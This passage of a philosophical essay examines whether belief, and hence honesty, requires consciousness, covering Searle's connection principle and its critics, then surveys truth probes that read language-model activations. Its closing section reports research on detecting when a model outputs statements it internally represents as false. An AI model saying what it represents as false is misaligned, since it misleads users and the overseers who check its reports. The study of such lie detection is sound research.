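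He applies the same account to a man who is told under hypnosis to crawl around on the floor after waking. The man later does so and says that he may have lost his watch there. Searle agrees that the man unconsciously intends to obey the hypnotist, but thinks this means only that the man's brain is in a state that could cause the conscious intention and the behaviour that goes with it. The man is not lying about the watch, because he believes his explanation, but he lacks access to the intention he is actually acting on.

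The move from the fourth step to the fifth needs unstated premises, which Ludwig (1993) supplies in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*. If only brain processes are present while Ida sleeps, and these are not sufficient by themselves to give her belief its aspectual shape, then the belief must get that shape from a relation to something else. On these premises, the only candidate is a conscious state, and the only suitable relation is that the sleeping state could be a conscious thought. Ludwig worries that this last premise may reflect a failure of imagination, and Searle himself called the argument "explanatory though not demonstrative". Functional theories of belief offer other candidates, for example that Ida's state is connected with thirst, taps and the word "water" but not with anything about hydrogen. Searle can exclude these only by saying that they too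 are third-person facts, so his argument then depends entirely on the third step.

### Ludwig's dilemma

Ludwig's main objection is to the claim that a sleeping person's neurons are not "sufficient" for aspectual shape. The word can mean logically sufficient or causally sufficient. One fact is logically sufficient for another if it guarantees the other by meaning alone, as being a triangle guarantees having three sides. It is causally sufficient if the laws of nature make the other follow, as heating an ice cube makes it melt.

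If Searle means that the neurons are not logically sufficient, he may well be right, since no description of Ida's neurons entails anything about water by meaning alone. But the neurons might still be causally sufficient, so that her sleeping brain produces a state that presents the stuff in the jug as water. Consciousness would then not be needed to explain how the state does this.

Suppose, then, that Searle means neurons are not causally sufficient for aspectual shape. If the reason is that they never are, they could not produce Ida's waking thoughts about water either, and Searle says explicitly that brain processes are causally sufficient for everything mental. The remaining possibility is that neurons can produce aspectual shape only when the resulting state is conscious. Believers in the deep unconscious deny this, so Searle cannot use it as a premise. Ludwig concludes that the argument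 either begs the question or proves too much.

Searle had already answered some similar objections. He said that aspectual shape always has its basis in neurons, much as neurons have theirs in molecules, but that specifying the neurons does not specify the aspectual shape. Ludwig points out that this is just as true when Ida is awake. There may be no answer to what conceptually constitutes the aspectual shape of her waking thought, except that it has that shape. The cause of that shape is something about her brain. Searle needs to explain why we can't give the same two answers when she is asleep.

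Searle's best reply is probably that something changes when Ida wakes up. She then experiences the water as water, so the aspect is plainly there, while nothing like this happens when she is asleep. But this shows only that people notice aspects in experience, not that aspects exist nowhere else. Shani, following David Rosenthal, complains that Searle never explains why conscious states have aspectual shape, and Kriegel (2003) raises the same objection in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?* Shani agrees with Searle that aspectual shape requires a point of view, but argues that organisms far too simple to be conscious already have a minimal one, because they act on their own behalf.

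Ludwig still thinks the connection principle is true. He thinks Searle asked the right kind of question about the wrong thing, and should have asked what makes an unconscious state one person's and not another's. If Ida and her brother are both asleep, something must make a particular belief about the jug hers rather than her brother's. Ludwig thinks the answer will involve something like the connection principle, but he leaves that argument for another occasion. His dilemma therefore defeats Searle's argument but gives no reason to think its conclusion false.

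### What "in principle" allows

Ned Block's objection starts from an imaginary population he calls the Less Conscious People. Their brains contain exactly the configuration that goes with wanting water in everyone else, and they look for water and drink it. But their brains are built so that they can never become conscious of wanting it. They seem to have a desire that is inaccessible to consciousness, which the connection principle rules out.

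Searle discusses this case and denies that it is a counterexample. He says the brain state can cause a conscious desire, because it does so in other people, which is why it was called a desire for water in the first place. Something in the Less Conscious People blocks the effect. He compares them to patients with blindsight, except that nothing has gone wrong with their brains.

Block replies with a case in which ordinary people are the ones with the blockage. In some dialects of English, speakers pronounce the "ng" in "finger" with a hard *g* and the "ng" in "singer" without one. Roughly, the rule is to leave out the hard *g* in words formed from verbs ending in "-ng" and pronounce it elsewhere. Speakers apparently haven't just memorised a list, because if someone tells them that "to bling" means to look under tables, they call a person who does so a "blinger", without the hard *g*. Yet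 they are not aware of applying any rule. Block then imagines the More Conscious People, who have the same brain state as these speakers but are aware of applying the rule. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers must have a blockage that the More Conscious People lack, so the rule is accessible to consciousness in principle. One can tell the same story about any deep unconscious state, so the connection principle excludes nothing.

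Searle needs a principled way to distinguish a brain in which something blocks awareness from a brain that lacks something awareness requires, and he doesn't provide one. He might answer that people really do consciously want water, whereas nobody has ever met the More Conscious People. But this would make the contents of one person's mind depend on who else exists. In a world inhabited only by the Less Conscious People, the same brain state, leading to the same drinking, would not be a desire for water. He might also say that the More Conscious People must have extra wiring that produces the awareness, but the people who consciously want water may also have wiring that the Less Conscious People lack.

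Searle does distinguish thinking about a rule from having the rule itself become conscious. A linguist who has worked out the rule for "singer" can think about it, but on Searle's view this doesn't make the hidden state conscious, just as thinking about one's liver doesn't make the liver conscious. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, argues that this distinction fails to save the principle. Either way, the distinction doesn't answer Block's example, because the More Conscious People are aware of using the rule, rather than learning about it from a book.

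### Which sense of "conscious"

Block also asks which sense of "conscious" Searle has in mind. If it is access consciousness, the connection principle looks arbitrary. Suppose that Ida's belief about the jug guided her hand, but the parts of her brain that produce speech had no access to it. The belief itself could be unchanged and still present the contents of the jug as water. Ida would need that access to report the belief, but it is hard to see why the belief's aspectual shape should depend on it.

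If Searle means phenomenal consciousness, the principle is more interesting but harder to apply, because he would have to know that there is nothing it is like to be in the states that cognitive scientists postulate. Block mentions an experiment by Lackner and Garrett in which people heard different material in each ear and attended to one ear. They could report only superficial things about the voice in the other ear, such as whether it was a man's or a woman's. Yet what that voice said influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the ear they were attending to. They could not report any experience of understanding the ignored voice, but Block points out that this may only mean that the experience was cut off from the parts of the mind that make reports. And even if felt states and reportable states always coincide, people may feel them because they can report them, rather than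 the other way round. An unconscious belief could then have its aspectual shape all along.

Searle replied that he meant felt experience and that the word "consciousness" has no other sense. He uses the word for the states of awareness that begin when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and last until the person falls asleep again, with dreams as a weaker form. He thinks Block confuses being unconscious with not paying attention. In his view, someone who arrives at the office with no memory of the drive was conscious of the traffic at the edge of their attention, because otherwise they would have crashed.

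The reply clarifies what the principle is about. Its treatment of the driver is less convincing because it relies on the assumption that nobody could drive through traffic without being conscious of it. Self-driving cars now drive through traffic, so either they are conscious or driving does not always require consciousness. Human drivers may still need it, but that is an empirical question about human brains, as Block wanted to treat it.

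### A word on the tip of the tongue

In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore doubt that Searle has a definite claim to defend. They argue that he hasn't found a version of the principle that is both plausible, meaning that it faces no obvious objection, and "tendentious", meaning that it conflicts with something cognitive scientists believe.

The weakest version of Searle's claim is that we can always conceive of an unconscious state being conscious. Cognitive scientists can accept this, and can even accept that the laws of nature allow it. Fodor and Lepore imagine a drug company inventing a pill that makes people aware of every mental process involved in using language. Anyone who took it could find out the rules of English by introspection, so many linguists would lose their jobs, but their theories would not be refuted. Another version is that for any unconscious state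 there could be a conscious state with the same content. Cognitive scientists can accept this too, because linguists already think consciously about rules of grammar.

A version that conflicts with cognitive science therefore has to be about particular states. On that version, the very state in Ida's head now could have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore reply that some states might not remain the same state if they became conscious. Whether a state is a belief, a doubt or a craving depends at least partly on what it does in someone's mental life, and making it conscious changes what it does. A large enough change may produce a different kind of state, and therefore a different state.

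Fodor and Lepore's example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this position guess wrong words that tend to share the first letter, number of syllables and stress pattern of the word they are looking for. On one explanation, every word a person knows has its own mental representation with a level of activation between 0 and 1, and the word comes to mind when the level crosses a threshold. Just below the threshold, the representation only influences the person's guesses. Influencing guesses and bringing the word to mind are very different effects, so perhaps a state of nearly remembering a word could not have been a state of remembering it. They compare a whisper and a shout of the same words, which have the same content, although a particular whisper probably could not have been a shout.

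They don't claim to know that the tip-of-the-tongue state is like this. They say that questions about which particular states could have been which others are hard to think about and may have no answers. They object that the connection principle requires every such question to have an answer, and always the same one.

*The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality* (González-Castán, 1999) quotes Searle's response that his critics have been misled by grammar. Because we use the phrases "conscious mental state" and "unconscious mental state", we imagine two sorts of object in the head. Searle says there is just a brain, which is sometimes conscious, and "talk of unconscious mental states is talk of the causal powers of the system". This avoids the puzzle about identity, because the state of nearly remembering a word doesn't have to be the same state as remembering it, as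 long as it can cause the person to remember.

González-Castán objects that if Ida's sleeping brain contains only a mechanism that can produce beliefs, then she has no beliefs while she sleeps, just as a seed can produce a tree without being one. An "unconscious belief" would then be no more a belief than a "false diamond" is a diamond. Searle's comparison with poison partly answers this, since poison on a shelf is still poison. The question is then whether "belief" is more like "poison", a word for what something can do, or more like "tree". Ordinary usage seems to favour Searle, since people readily say that sleeping children believe things.

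The reply helps less with the other half of Fodor and Lepore's complaint. Searle now has to say when a brain state counts as *capable* of causing a conscious thought. If it counts when it would cause one in someone who took the pill, then rules of grammar may qualify, and he has no disagreement with linguists. If it has to cause the thought without such help, then on his view the Less Conscious People have no desire for water. Block's example and the pill expose the same weakness, and I know of nothing in Searle's replies that fixes it.

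### States and creatures

Searle conflates two claims. His claim about states, which is the connection principle proper, is that each unconscious state with content must itself be potentially conscious. His claim about creatures is that only a being that could have conscious states with content can have any states with content. As Kriegel observes, the claim about states entails the claim about creatures, because if one of a creature's states could be conscious, then the creature could have a conscious state. The claim about creatures doesn't entail the claim about states. For example, Ida might have conscious beliefs about water and also follow rules of grammar that could never become conscious. The claim about states would then be false, but the claim about creatures could still be true.

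The examples of grammar rules, the More Conscious People and words on the tip of the tongue bear on the claim about states, because they concern hidden states in people who are conscious of other things. The usual worry about a language model is that it may not be conscious of anything, and only the claim about creatures is relevant to that worry.

Fodor and Lepore are surprisingly sympathetic to the claim that only a creature that could be conscious can have contentful states. They call a creature that has such states but could not be conscious an "intentional zombie", and they agree that at first sight such a creature seems impossible. They set the matter aside because cognitive scientists study people and animals, which as far as anyone knows are conscious at least some of the time, so cognitive science doesn't require intentional zombies to be possible. That was reasonable in the 1990s,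 but someone who now explains a chatbot's answers by its beliefs does require this, unless the chatbot could be conscious. Fodor and Lepore also mention that philosophers who try to explain content in terms of natural relations, as Fodor himself did, assume that something can be enough for content without being enough for consciousness. These philosophers would have to give up that assumption if the claim about creatures were true.

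Fodor and Lepore don't accept that Searle has explained why intentional zombies are impossible. He can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish real content from as-if content, but they say that, for all he has shown, the humidity or the time of day could distinguish them just as well.

Searle's argument borrows from W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist translating an unknown language in which people use a certain word whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and everything the speakers say will fit either meaning if the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which they mean. Searle thinks this is wrong about people, who know that they mean rabbits, but right about zombies. If engineers built a zombie that looks for water, and programmed it to say that it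 wants water and does not want H₂O, nothing would make its word "water" mean water rather than H₂O. It would therefore have no aspectual shapes and, by the second step of Searle's argument, no contentful states.

Quine's argument is about behaviour, but engineers can also look inside the zombie. Suppose they find one internal state linked to thirst, taps and rivers, and another linked to hydrogen, oxygen and the periodic table. The zombie draws different conclusions from the two states and has to learn that they concern the same stuff. A functionalist would say that thinking of water as water, and not as H₂O, consists in having a state that works like the first one. Searle would answer that these are third-person facts and that someone could always interpret them differently. But Ludwig's question applies here too. Someone could also interpret Ida's neurons differently, yet Searle thinks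 they cause her to have definite thoughts about water when she is awake. If neurons can do this, he needs a reason why the zombie's circuits can't. His reason is that the zombie isn't conscious, but whether that matters is the point in dispute.

So Searle has not established the claim about creatures, but nobody in this exchange refutes it, and two of his sharpest critics find it attractive, at least at first sight.

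### A machine that could never be conscious

Suppose Searle's claim is true, and a kitchen robot that could never be conscious says there is water in the jug. The statement may be accurate, and the robot may be as dependable as a good thermometer. But the robot has no belief for the statement to match, so the statement is neither honest nor dishonest. If its sensors register water and it says the jug is empty, it isn't lying, although it would mislead a thirsty person just as a lie would. Training the robot to say whatever its sensors indicate would make it reliable in a way that resembles honesty.

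Searle wanted cognitive scientists to stop saying that an unconscious rule causes the behaviour that fits it, and to say instead that some mechanism causes a pattern of behaviour and that the pattern is useful to the organism. He compared this to the change Darwin's successors made when they stopped explaining an animal's traits by purposes. On this account, the robot's circuits cause its statements to agree with the contents of jugs, and people keep such robots because the agreement is useful to them.

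In an exchange with Searle, Chalmers takes a less strict view, on which many mental words have two interpretations, one that requires consciousness and one that doesn't. Subliminal perception, for instance, is perception only in the weaker sense. If "belief" also has two senses, the robot lacks beliefs in the strong sense but may have them in the weak sense, which is close to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls belief*. Searle would say that attributing beliefs in the weak sense is like saying that water tries to get to the bottom of the hill. The comparison seems unfair, because the robot uses the same information to answer questions, fill glasses and correct its own mistakes, while describing a stream as trying to go downhill adds nothing to what gravity already explains.

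### A machine whose consciousness is unknown

For a chatbot that may or may not be conscious, the claim about creatures gives only a necessary condition for belief. A conscious machine could still produce sentences unrelated to its experience. Consistent answers don't settle whether a machine has beliefs either, because one with only as-if beliefs could give the same answers.

Searle's condition is also that the machine *could* be conscious, which raises the difficulty about blockages again. On his account, this capacity must come from features the system already has, as a poison's capacity to harm does. A computer therefore doesn't acquire beliefs just because its owner could replace it with something conscious. But if a small change to a machine's software would make it conscious, Searle gives no rule for deciding whether the unmodified machine was blocked from consciousness or lacked something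 essential to it.

People who are unsure about all this can still work out how much the claim should affect them. Let *r* be the probability that the claim about creatures is true, and *c* the probability that a particular machine could be conscious. If these are independent, the chance that the claim is true and the machine fails its condition is *r*(1 − *c*), and so

P(the machine has beliefs) ≤ 1 − *r*(1 − *c*).

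Someone who is certain that Searle is right about creatures can be no more confident that the machine has beliefs than that it could be conscious. Someone who gives Searle's claim an even chance, and puts the chance that the machine could be conscious at 20 per cent, can be at most 60 per cent confident that it has beliefs. How close to that limit they should go depends on the other evidence, including what researchers find inside the machine.

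## Other arguments that belief needs a conscious believer

Belief may need a conscious believer even if Searle's argument fails. Searle thought no state can be about anything unless it can become conscious. Someone can reject that and still hold that an unconscious state is a belief only if its owner could consciously judge its content true.

### Endorsing what a state represents

Overgaard and Salice (2019) defend this narrower claim in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*. They start from the near-truism that to believe something is to take it to be true, which they call endorsing it. For example, someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and found them equal still sees them as unequal but doesn't endorse what they see.

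Overgaard and Salice argue that endorsing something requires a disposition to consciously judge it true. The judgement need not occur, since most beliefs are dormant most of the time. But if the believer is awake and clear-headed, isn't self-deceived and considers the matter, the content should seem true to them.

They support this partly by ruling out alternatives. Endorsing a claim can't just mean being ready to draw conclusions from it, because someone who assumes a claim to refute it does that too. It also can't just mean being ready to act on the claim. William Alston described a military commander who has to move his troops without reliable information about the enemy. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives orders on that basis. A commander who believed this might give the same orders, but Alston's commander has no settled view about whether the enemy is there.

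In a more direct argument, Overgaard and Salice imagine a person to whom a claim would never seem true, however carefully the person considered it and however well their mind was working. They argue that it would be odd to insist that this person takes the claim to be true, just as it would be odd to insist, on the evidence of a brain scan, that someone likes the taste of chilli when they are not disposed to enjoy it.

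Unconscious rules of grammar are less of a problem for this argument than for Searle's. Most English speakers can't state the rule that puts the verb before its subject in "Many times have I told him", and if they work it out from examples, they are forming a new belief. Overgaard and Salice can therefore accept the unconscious rules that linguists describe and deny only that ordinary speakers believe them.

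Repressed beliefs are harder to explain, since a person can't easily bring them to mind. Overgaard and Salice suggest that repression may work like packing around a fragile glass, which stops the glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. A repressed belief would then still involve a disposition to judge, but repression would stop the person from exercising it. Ned Block's question of how to tell a blocked capacity from a missing one applies here too, and Overgaard and Salice do not specify the conditions that would distinguish them.

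The elimination is the weakest part of the argument. Alston's commander resembles a believer only while he is giving orders. He would want better odds than a believer to bet on where the enemy was. If a scout reported that the hill was empty, he would change his plan without the surprise a believer would feel. Overgaard and Salice themselves suggest that a person's bets may reflect how strongly they endorse something. A functionalist can say that endorsement consists in the whole pattern of inference, action, surprise and revision, and that the commander doesn't fit it.

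### Whether access would be enough

Some philosophers accept that a believer must be able to bring beliefs to mind but think this requires only access consciousness. On this view, a machine that could use its stored information in reasoning and speech might count as a believer without feeling anything.

Overgaard and Salice doubt that a creature with no felt experience could have access consciousness. Access and experience might be the same thing under different descriptions, as water and H₂O are. Or access might depend on experience, as a glass's fragility depends on its structure. Block's imaginary blindsight patient does not settle this, because the patient lacks visual experience of one thing but has many other experiences. Block thinks that access counts as a kind of consciousness only in creatures that also have felt experience.

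That may only show that "consciousness" is the wrong word for a machine's access to its information. Overgaard and Salice also give a deeper reply. Suppose Jack believes that penguins live at the South Pole, and the content of this belief is poised for use in his reasoning. He may still not be thinking about penguins. If bringing the belief to mind were only a matter of access, it would consist in a further state with the same content becoming poised for use. But Jack already had a state with that content poised for use. Adding a state that represents him as having the belief would not help, since it too would merely be poised for use. Overgaard and Salice conclude that the missing element is felt experience.

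The missing element could be use rather than experience. When a child asks Jack where penguins live, information that was merely available begins to shape his answer. Something similar happens when a question to a chatbot activates information stored in its weights. Overgaard and Salice concede that they haven't shown that experience is the only candidate, and they leave it to their opponents to propose another. Use seems a reasonable one, unless information can affect what a system does without the system itself judging anything.

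### Representation for someone

Kriegel develops an argument of Colin McGinn's that addresses this possibility. Tracks in the snow carry information about where a thief went, but until somebody notices them they don't present the thief's path to anyone. A conscious experience of a laptop presents the laptop to the person having the experience. McGinn therefore describes conscious content as having two faces, one turned towards the object and one towards the subject. He thinks only states with this inward face are about anything in their own right, and that only conscious states have it.

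Unconscious states would then get their content from interpretation. Suppose a woman says she is flying to the capital of Georgia and boards a plane to Atlanta. An observer can make sense of this by attributing to her an unconscious belief that Atlanta is the capital. But if the observer's interpretation is also unconscious, it needs an interpreter too. The chain has to end with a conscious interpreter, so in a world without consciousness nothing would be about anything.

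David Rosenthal's theory of consciousness could reverse this dependence. Rosenthal holds that a person is aware of a mental state by having another, usually unconscious, state about it. If so, being present to a subject is a product of unconscious representation. Kriegel replies that people know this presence from the inside, and never know anything unconscious that way. Franz Brentano's older view that a conscious state represents itself as well as its object is easier to accommodate, because ordinary representation could still depend on this self-representation. A machine might have states with that structure, but on Brentano's view it would then be conscious.

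The argument assumes that content must be present to a subject. A functionalist can answer that a state represents something for a system when the system uses it to navigate. A robot uses its map of a building this way, while snow does not use the tracks in it. Kriegel finds McGinn's description of experience accurate but ends by calling it "an open question" whether representation depends on consciousness.

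### What happens to beliefs during sleep

McGinn's view is a version of the phenomenal intentionality theory. Intentionality means being about something, and on this theory it comes from felt experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes stronger and weaker versions. On the strongest, every state with content consists of experience. On the more popular moderate version, some states with content don't consist of experience, but they get their content at least partly from states that do.

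One reason to accept the theory is that experience seems to be enough for content by itself. It is hard to conceive of someone having an experience of red without representing redness, but less obvious why playing a certain causal role should make a state about anything. Another reason is that experience could explain how people mean one thing rather than another. If a person has never added numbers as large as 57, everything they have done fits addition, but it also fits a rule that agrees with addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Defenders of the theory say that what it is like to think about addition determines that the person means addition rather than the other rule.

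This second argument requires thoughts to have a feel of their own, beyond any words or images that accompany them. Terence Horgan and John Tienson try to show this with the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They say that the two readings feel different although the words are the same. Critics attribute the difference to accompanying imagery. Many philosophers also reject the argument's implication that if all the physical facts don't determine what someone means, but experience does, then experience is something over and above the physical facts.

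Like Searle, defenders of the theory have to account for the beliefs of people in dreamless sleep, and many adopt his answer that these beliefs are dispositions to have conscious thoughts. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, objects with the case of Tom, who always puts his office keys in his pocket after using an exercise bike at the gym. Today he leaves them in the bike's cupholder and sets off for his office, intending to unlock the door. Schiller thinks Tom believes his keys are in his pocket, even though he would realise at once that he had left them at the gym if someone asked whether he had them. If so, Tom is disposed to judge the opposite of what he believes.

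Schiller points out that Tom might do more than act out of habit. He might change his plans in ways that only make sense if he thinks he has the keys, such as choosing a side door that needs a key. Someone who defines belief by conscious judgement alone could reply that Tom is disposed to judge that the keys are in his pocket until the question removes that disposition. Schiller finds this strained, since considering the question is supposed to reveal what Tom was disposed to judge. The objection is fairly persuasive against that definition, but Schiller notes that it doesn't affect accounts like Eric Schwitzgebel's, which include dispositions to act. The example also shows a limit on what honest answers reveal, because Tom's honest reply, "I left them at the gym", doesn't report the belief he was acting on a moment before.

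Galen Strawson avoids the problem by denying that dormant beliefs have content. He writes that "to have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state", but only to be disposed to enter one. An honest statement would then have to match what the speaker judges while making it, because there would be no stored content to match.

Kriegel's later work proposes instead that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. The interpreter is an imaginary, perfectly rational being who knows all the relevant facts, and whose conscious thoughts are the source of the content. As the encyclopedia states it, the theory doesn't require the state to belong to a conscious creature. A machine that felt nothing might therefore have states with content, so the theory leaves more room for machine belief than it first appears to.

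Mendelovici argues in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions* that only a person's own interpretation can give them a belief. Similarly, if someone at dinner lets a salt shaker stand for a getaway car, it stands for the car only for that person and anyone who goes along with it. On this view, someone believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, even while thinking about something else, because they are disposed to accept this content as their own when it comes to mind. People have such beliefs because they ascribe them to themselves.

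On this view, users can't give a chatbot beliefs by treating it as a believer. A chatbot also doesn't ascribe a belief to itself by saying "I believe", because Mendelovici holds that self-ascription ultimately rests on conscious thought. She allows that AI systems without consciousness may have a believer's dispositions, internal states that function like beliefs, or behaviour that people can predict by treating them as believers. Each of these counts as belief on one of the theories that leave out experience. She says they may help explain behaviour but need not represent anything, so they are not beliefs in her sense.

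### Companies that lie

People often say that companies lie, though few think that companies have experiences. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of BP's statement that the dispersants for cleaning up its oil spill were safe. If this was a lie, BP must have believed that they were unsafe. If BP can believe something without having experiences, perhaps a machine can too.

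Whether this follows depends on what it is for a company to believe something. On joint acceptance accounts, a group can believe something because its members agree to accept it. Jennifer Lackey objects, in an abstract for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, that such accounts treat standard cases of group lying as group belief. An article published by Oxford University Press describes a lightly fictionalised Philip Morris that knows of massive evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. If its directors agreed to maintain that smoking is safe, and agreeing were enough for the company to believe it, the company's public denials would be honest. Schwengerer (2022) argues in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* that Lackey's cases are not decisive. Still, if a group believed whatever it decided to say, none of its official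 statements could be lies.

On Lackey's own account, as *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) explains, a group believes something when a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their combined grounds are not substantively incoherent. Philip Morris counts as a liar on this account, but the company is a poor model for a machine because its belief consists of the beliefs of conscious people, and a chatbot is not made up of people.

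A rival account, which Lackey calls premise-based aggregation, is a closer comparison. Suppose three directors agree that a drug is ready for sale if and only if it is effective, safe and affordable. Each director doubts that the drug meets a different one of these conditions but accepts that it meets the other two.

| | Effective? | Safe? | Affordable? | Ready for sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
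| **Director 2** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

On the premise-based account, the company believes that the drug is ready, because a majority accepts each condition. The company could honestly announce this, although any director who stated it as a personal opinion would be lying. If the account is right, the company has a belief that no conscious being holds.

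Several defenders of group belief accept that a group's beliefs can be separate from its members' beliefs. Christian List and Philip Pettit think a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, and Deborah Tollefsen holds that a group can have beliefs and intentions without being phenomenally conscious. Overgaard and Salice reply that a belief's owner must be the one disposed to make the conscious judgement. If Jack's head contained tiny people who knew the rules of grammar, Jack still wouldn't believe those rules, and by the same reasoning the judgements of a company's directors are not the company's own.

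Margaret Gilbert objects to judging groups by standards drawn from individuals and proposes that collective belief is a different kind of belief. Overgaard and Salice answer that whatever is enough for a company to believe something should be enough for a person, unless there is a good reason otherwise. If having content and influencing behaviour were enough, ordinary speakers would believe rules of grammar they have never heard of. If acting and issuing statements were enough, Alston's commander would believe that the enemy was on the hill.

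This reply works against undemanding accounts of group belief, but a defender of group belief can set stricter conditions. A company might report its estimate of a drug's risks, use it to budget for lawsuits, and revise it after a new trial. A hidden rule of grammar does much less, and the commander would not treat his assumption as an estimate. If a person had an unconscious state that played all these roles, calling it a belief would not seem absurd.

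Overgaard and Salice argue only that a group can't have beliefs without being conscious. They allow that groups may have states that merely resemble beliefs, and that these may be all we need to predict a group's behaviour. They also leave open that groups might be conscious, as Schwitzgebel has argued the United States probably is if materialism is true.

### What the listener would lack

If machines too can have only belief-like states, a listener may wonder whether a report that matches such a state lacks anything except the name "honest".

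Suppose villagers ask the commander whether the road over the hill is safe, and he says that the enemy is up there. His statement matches the assumption behind his orders, but it misleads the villagers about how much he knows. They wanted to hear what he takes to be true. If a machine never takes anything to be true, all its reports might be like this, expressing only assumptions that are useful for the task.

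But the villagers could find out what they need by asking how likely he thinks it is and what evidence he has. A machine can also keep its working assumptions apart from its best estimates, and report the estimates. Suppose a medical program tells a patient that two drugs are safe to take together. The patient has the information they wanted from an honest doctor if the statement matches the program's best estimate, which also guides its prescriptions and changes with new evidence. A statement that contradicts the estimate can do as much harm as a lie, as with the kitchen robot that misreports the jug. Both points hold even if we call the program's state belief-like rather than a belief.

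A doctor also vouches for what they say, and the patient can hold them responsible for a lie. This responsibility matters, but it may not require conscious experience. Overgaard and Salice mention an argument by Björnsson and Hess that groups can be moral agents if they have states that work like guilt, whether or not they feel guilty. Patients could also hold the program's developers responsible, as they now do with companies.

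The case for a real loss is stronger when people want someone's opinion for its own sake. Suppose a widow reads her eulogy for her husband to a chatbot and asks what it thought. The chatbot says it found the eulogy moving, and this answer matches an internal estimate that predicts well how mourners will respond. The answer could help her decide whether to revise the eulogy. But if she wanted to know that somebody had listened and been moved, and the chatbot felt nothing, she did not get what she asked for, however well the answer matched its internal state.

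## Representations of truth inside language models

Researchers must find a chatbot's internal estimates before they can compare them with what it says. They mostly use truth probes, which are meant to detect from a model's activations whether it is processing a true or false statement. These probes work well on plain facts, but critics have doubted from the start that they detect beliefs.

### How to build a truth probe

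*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) follows the usual method. It starts with 1,594 labelled statements about cities, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The method requires statements that people can label with certainty, about facts the model should have had a good chance to learn.

The researchers run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token, the full stop. A token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activations at the full stop can reflect the whole statement. Each layer of the model produces its own list of numbers for that token, and they train a separate probe for each layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a model made by Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers.

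Let *h* be the list for one statement and *μ* the average list over all the training statements. The probe has one weight for each of the 4,096 positions, and these weights form a list *w*. Its estimate that the statement is true is

*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The function σ then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts *w* until the estimates are close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. If we picture each list of activations as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, *w* is an arrow in that space, and points further in the arrow's direction get higher estimates. Researchers therefore call *w* a truth direction.

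Finally, they test the probe on statements it was not trained on. Poulis and colleagues hold back 478 of the city statements for this. A test on a new topic is more demanding, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights might separate true from false statements about cities using a geographic pattern unrelated to truth. This is less likely if the probe also works on statements about animals and chemical elements.

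### Two early methods

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes of this general kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They used 6,084 statements on six topics, training each probe on five topics and testing it on the sixth. Each probe was a small neural network, which can draw more complicated boundaries than a single direction can. The probes performed well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and obtained similar results. Their probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

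Levinstein and Herrmann then added "not" to some of the sentences. Probes that had classified over 80 per cent of scientific facts correctly were right on only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated versions, which is worse than chance. The researchers trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes were right on only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated facts. A probe could be trained on "The earth orbits the sun", labelled "true", and still be unreliable on "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

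Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. Labels limit a probe's training to questions that people can answer, and the most useful probe would work on questions that they can't. The team relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" (*x*⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (*x*⁻), and trains a probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1. It does this by minimising a consistency loss,

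*L*(consistency) = (1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))².

If the probe gives the statements 0.9 and 0.3, the sum is 1.2 and the loss is 0.04. But a probe could reduce this loss to zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so the method adds a confidence loss,

*L*(confidence) = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

Answering 0.5 to both now gives a loss of 0.25, while answering 0.99 and 0.01 gives a loss of almost zero. Training minimises the average sum of the two losses. Neither formula depends on which statement is true.

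Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80 per cent on many sets of questions. The probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which suggested that a model might represent a statement as true and still output that it was false. Accuracy was lower, at 62 per cent, on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as current chatbots.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, accuracy fell to between 50 and 57 per cent. The lowest possible score is 50, because the answers of a probe that is usually wrong can be reversed. Yet the losses were very low. In the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Detecting "not" meets both of the method's conditions, since exactly one sentence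 in each pair contains a negation. Burns and colleagues had included a step to remove such differences, but it did not work here.

### Truth and properties that go with it

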